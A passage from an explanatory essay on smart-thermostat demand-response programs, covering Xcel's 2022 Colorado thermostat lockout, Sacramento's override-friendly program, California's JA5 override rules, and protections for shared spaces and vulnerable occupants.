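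Customers had received $100 for joining and $25 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that they could normally override Xcel's adjustments, but not during energy emergencies. Xcel's Minnesota terms show how such an exception can work, though Colorado's may have differed. Customers there could opt out of "voluntary" events, which Xcel had historically called no more than ten times a season, but not "mandatory" ones. Xcel could call mandatory events only after a Level 2 alert, meaning the grid can no longer meet customers' expected demand, and Xcel promised to notify customers by email.

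Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that this was the first such lockout in the program's six years. Romine blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use.

Over the following week, Denver7 heard from people who said they had never joined. Thomas Nunley reported getting no notice and no rewards, and said the thermostat wouldn't respond. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a technician, who found nothing wrong with the air conditioner. Bledsoe was not in AC Rewards but had joined an older Xcel program about ten years earlier, so some of the other complaints may also have come from people who had forgotten signing up. That is still a problem with consent, because a decision made ten years ago is weak evidence of what a household wants now. Romine agreed that Xcel should communicate better and said more events were possible if the heat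 continued.

The lockout doesn't seem to have stopped the program from growing, but the evidence is weak. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of 2022. Only one of those months came after the lockout, and the figure doesn't subtract people who left. The update does not mention the lockout in its account of residential demand response.

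It is also unclear whether Xcel could do the same today. Its current sign-up page says that customers in Colorado and four other states can "opt out of any event, any time", though that page is not a contract. Google has also told Xcel customers with its Nest thermostats that "you will always remain in control", without mentioning an emergency exception. In August 2025, when hot weather again coincided with a power plant outage, Xcel issued an alert asking customers to use less electricity (O'Connor, 2026, *Electricity Demand Response*).

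### How Sacramento manages without a lock

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District always lets customers override, even though it can call events for emergencies as well as to save money. Its program had more than 30,000 participants by early 2026, making it larger than Xcel's was at the time of the lockout. Liddell and colleagues report a maximum of 15 events a summer, each up to four hours long. In their survey, only 6% of ordinary participants said they were unlikely to stay.

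Sacramento has to make its savings dependable in other ways, because the program's value as a substitute for power plants depends on the hour when it saves the least. One is to stagger the start times. Suppose each home saves 1.3 kW in its first hour, 0.8 kW in its second, 0.5 kW in its third and 0.3 kW in its fourth. The table compares starting 100 homes together with starting 46 in the first hour and 18 more in each later hour.

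| Hour | All 100 start together | Staggered start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 kW | 60 kW |
| 2 | 80 kW | 60 kW |
| 3 | 50 kW | 61 kW |
| 4 | 30 kW | 61 kW |

Staggering doubles the saving in the worst hour, from 30 to 60 kW, but reduces the four-hour total from 290 to about 240 kWh. It also shortens the event for more than half the homes, so fewer people should want to override. The real program's savings became steadier from year to year as the utility refined this method.

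Sacramento also offers an optional tariff that makes overriding more expensive. Customers pay 2 cents less per kWh at most times in summer and 50 cents more during events. Running a 3 kW air conditioner during an event therefore costs an extra $1.50 an hour, as much as the discount saves on 75 kWh. Only 573 customers were on this tariff in 2025, and until 2026 the utility recruited mainly households that would save money without changing their habits, so the results can't show how a typical household would respond to the price.

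### What California requires

California gives occupants the clearest right to override. Joint Appendix JA5 of the California Energy Commission's *2025 Reference Appendices* (2025) requires "occupant controlled smart thermostats" to let occupants change the thermostat's settings and its response to events "at any time, including during price events or Demand Response Periods". It makes no exception for emergencies. The Commission adopted this edition on September 11, 2024, and it applies to building permit applications from January 1, 2026. The Commission's *Appendix JA5* (2022) already had the same override wording.

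The appendix also limits what a remote party can do by default:

- An event moves the setpoint by 4 °F (2.2 °C), unless the occupant chooses another amount.
- Occupants can choose a fixed event setpoint instead, which starts at 82 °F (28 °C) for cooling and 60 °F (16 °C) for heating.
- Nobody can remotely set the thermostat above 90 °F (32 °C) or below 50 °F (10 °C), unless the occupant changes those limits.
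- The display must indicate when an event is in progress.

An override ends the thermostat's response to that event. When no event is under way, the appendix sets no minimum duration for a manual setting. A learned controller could therefore replace the occupant's setpoint after an hour and still comply with the override clause, even though this would make the override nearly useless.

The duty covers thermostats, so it wouldn't stop a utility from using a separate switch on the air conditioner. Manufacturers certify their own products. The appendix extends the right to an occupant's "representative". This helps if the representative is a relative or carer, but would defeat the purpose if a landlord claimed the role.

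Office workers have much less power to override. Energy Code Ace's *Section 110.12* requires systems in non-residential buildings with digital controls in each zone to be able to raise the cooling setpoint by at least 4 °F in all noncritical zones during an event. "Authorized facility operators" must be able to disable this response, but the section gives the people in those zones no similar power. The code requires only the capability, and according to Energy Code Ace, the building's owner or operator decides whether to enable it and join a program.

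### Is a lockout worth it?

The best argument for a lockout is that the alternative may be worse. If demand exceeds supply, it can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. O'Connor describes rolling blackouts as a way for utilities to prevent a larger failure. A house at 79 °F with the lights and refrigerator working is clearly better than one with no power.

But most events are not that close to a blackout, and utilities can often buy the same reliability in advance. Suppose each of Xcel's 22,000 homes saved 1 kW and overrides would have removed a quarter of the total. Xcel could have made up the difference with about 7,300 more homes, at a cost of roughly $920,000 in first-year payments. If overrides removed half the saving, as they can late in a long event, it would have needed another 22,000 homes. This is expensive but possible if the utility starts months before the emergency. On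 the day, a lockout may be the only quick option left. That supports a narrow emergency exception with an outside trigger, like the one in Xcel's Minnesota terms, but not lockouts for ordinary peaks.

Overrides also shift costs to other customers, because someone who collects $25 a year and overrides every event is paid for nothing. When a South Dakota regulator asked about this, Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracks opt-outs and may remove customers who abuse them. Removal addresses the unfair payment without forcing anyone to stay in a hot house. Sacramento's event price does too, although it is harder on people with little money. In IBPSA-USA's *How can we make Demand Response programs more attractive to residential customers?*, Kathryn Kaspar points out that a household that keeps its thermostat low in winter may be trying to save on bills, so a utility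 shouldn't assume that it tolerates cold well. She suggests letting households choose among several sizes of temperature change, which would leave the larger changes to people who mind them less.

Xcel answers the consent objection by saying that customers volunteered and received money. This is a reasonable answer for an adult who read the terms and lives alone, but a weaker one for a customer's partner, children and guests, or for someone who joined ten years ago. Talarico knew about the program but did not know that it could lock the thermostat. A utility could address much of this objection by explaining the emergency exception on the sign-up page, reminding customers every summer and putting a notice on the thermostat.

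Lockouts also hide discomfort. Xcel said it locked out 22,000 customers, but WPXI, a Pittsburgh station, gives the same number for the program's entire membership, so the figure doesn't show how many people tried to change the temperature. In data used to train a controller, that afternoon's setpoints would make thousands of households appear comfortable at 79 °F. The utility could record override attempts while keeping the lock, which would show where it caused the most trouble. A short survey afterward could reach people who didn't try.

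### Several people, one thermostat

In a shared room, one person's override changes the temperature for everyone. If one person wants 21 °C and another wants 24 °C, no setting satisfies both. A system that always applies the latest override gives control to whoever is most persistent.

Employers sometimes respond by locking the thermostat. This ends the argument in the room but gives the decision to someone who doesn't sit there. A narrow permitted range would limit how much one person can change the temperature for everyone else, while still letting the group adjust it on a hot afternoon. Desk fans and small heaters can address some of the remaining differences in preference.

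Voting, as in the Singapore field test, is fairer than letting the latest change win, but the same person can lose every time. If three colleagues keep the room 2 K too cold for a fourth, that person accumulates 80 kelvin-hours of discomfort over five eight-hour days, while the others accumulate none. A controller could give more weight to whoever has accumulated the most discomfort, though people could then exaggerate their complaints. If a conflict lasts for weeks, moving a desk is probably better than any voting rule.

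### Infants, older people and the ill

A right to override protects only people who can use it. An infant can't work a thermostat or explain what is wrong, and its small body gains and loses heat quickly. Older people often sweat less and may not notice that a room has become dangerously hot or cold. Heart and lung disease make temperature extremes riskier, some medicines interfere with sweating, and a person with dementia may not connect feeling unwell with the thermostat. For these people, a lack of overrides is even weaker evidence of comfort than usual.

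They therefore need temperature limits as well as an override. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines recommend at least 18 °C indoors in cold weather, and more for vulnerable people. For those who choose a fixed event setpoint, California's default for heating is 60 °F, more than 2 °C below that minimum, and its remote limits of 50 and 90 °F are much too wide to protect a frail person. These limits also apply to the setpoint, and the room can get hotter than the setpoint if the air conditioner is too weak or a separate switch has turned it off. A better safeguard would release the lock when the measured room temperature passes a safe limit, preferably using a sensor in the room where the person sleeps.

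Whether ill people are exempt currently depends heavily on where they are. California's demand response requirements exempt healthcare facilities, but a patient recovering at home gets no such exemption. Xcel's Minnesota terms contain no medical exemption from mandatory events. A customer can leave the program after a diagnosis or a birth, but anyone who leaves in the first year can't rejoin for 12 months. Customers who accepted a free thermostat may have to pay for it if they leave within two years.

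Utilities can identify some vulnerable customers. Denver7 reports that Xcel gives people who depend on electricity for medical needs 72 hours' notice before it cuts power to prevent wildfires, but Melina Tayah of the Colorado Center on Law and Policy warned that many Coloradans won't receive these notices. Utilities also can't give advance notice of an unexpected outage like the one in Pueblo.

A blackout would be even more dangerous than a lockout for medically vulnerable customers, since it would stop medical devices as well as cooling, but preventing one doesn't require locking their thermostats. If 5% of Xcel's 22,000 customers were exempt, the program would lose about 1.1 of its 22 MW. Because the loss would be small, a utility could let customers exempt themselves by pressing a "health" button on the thermostat, without a doctor's letter. Some people would misuse it, but the utility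 could review frequent use after the emergency, when a mistake would no longer leave anyone in a dangerously hot room.
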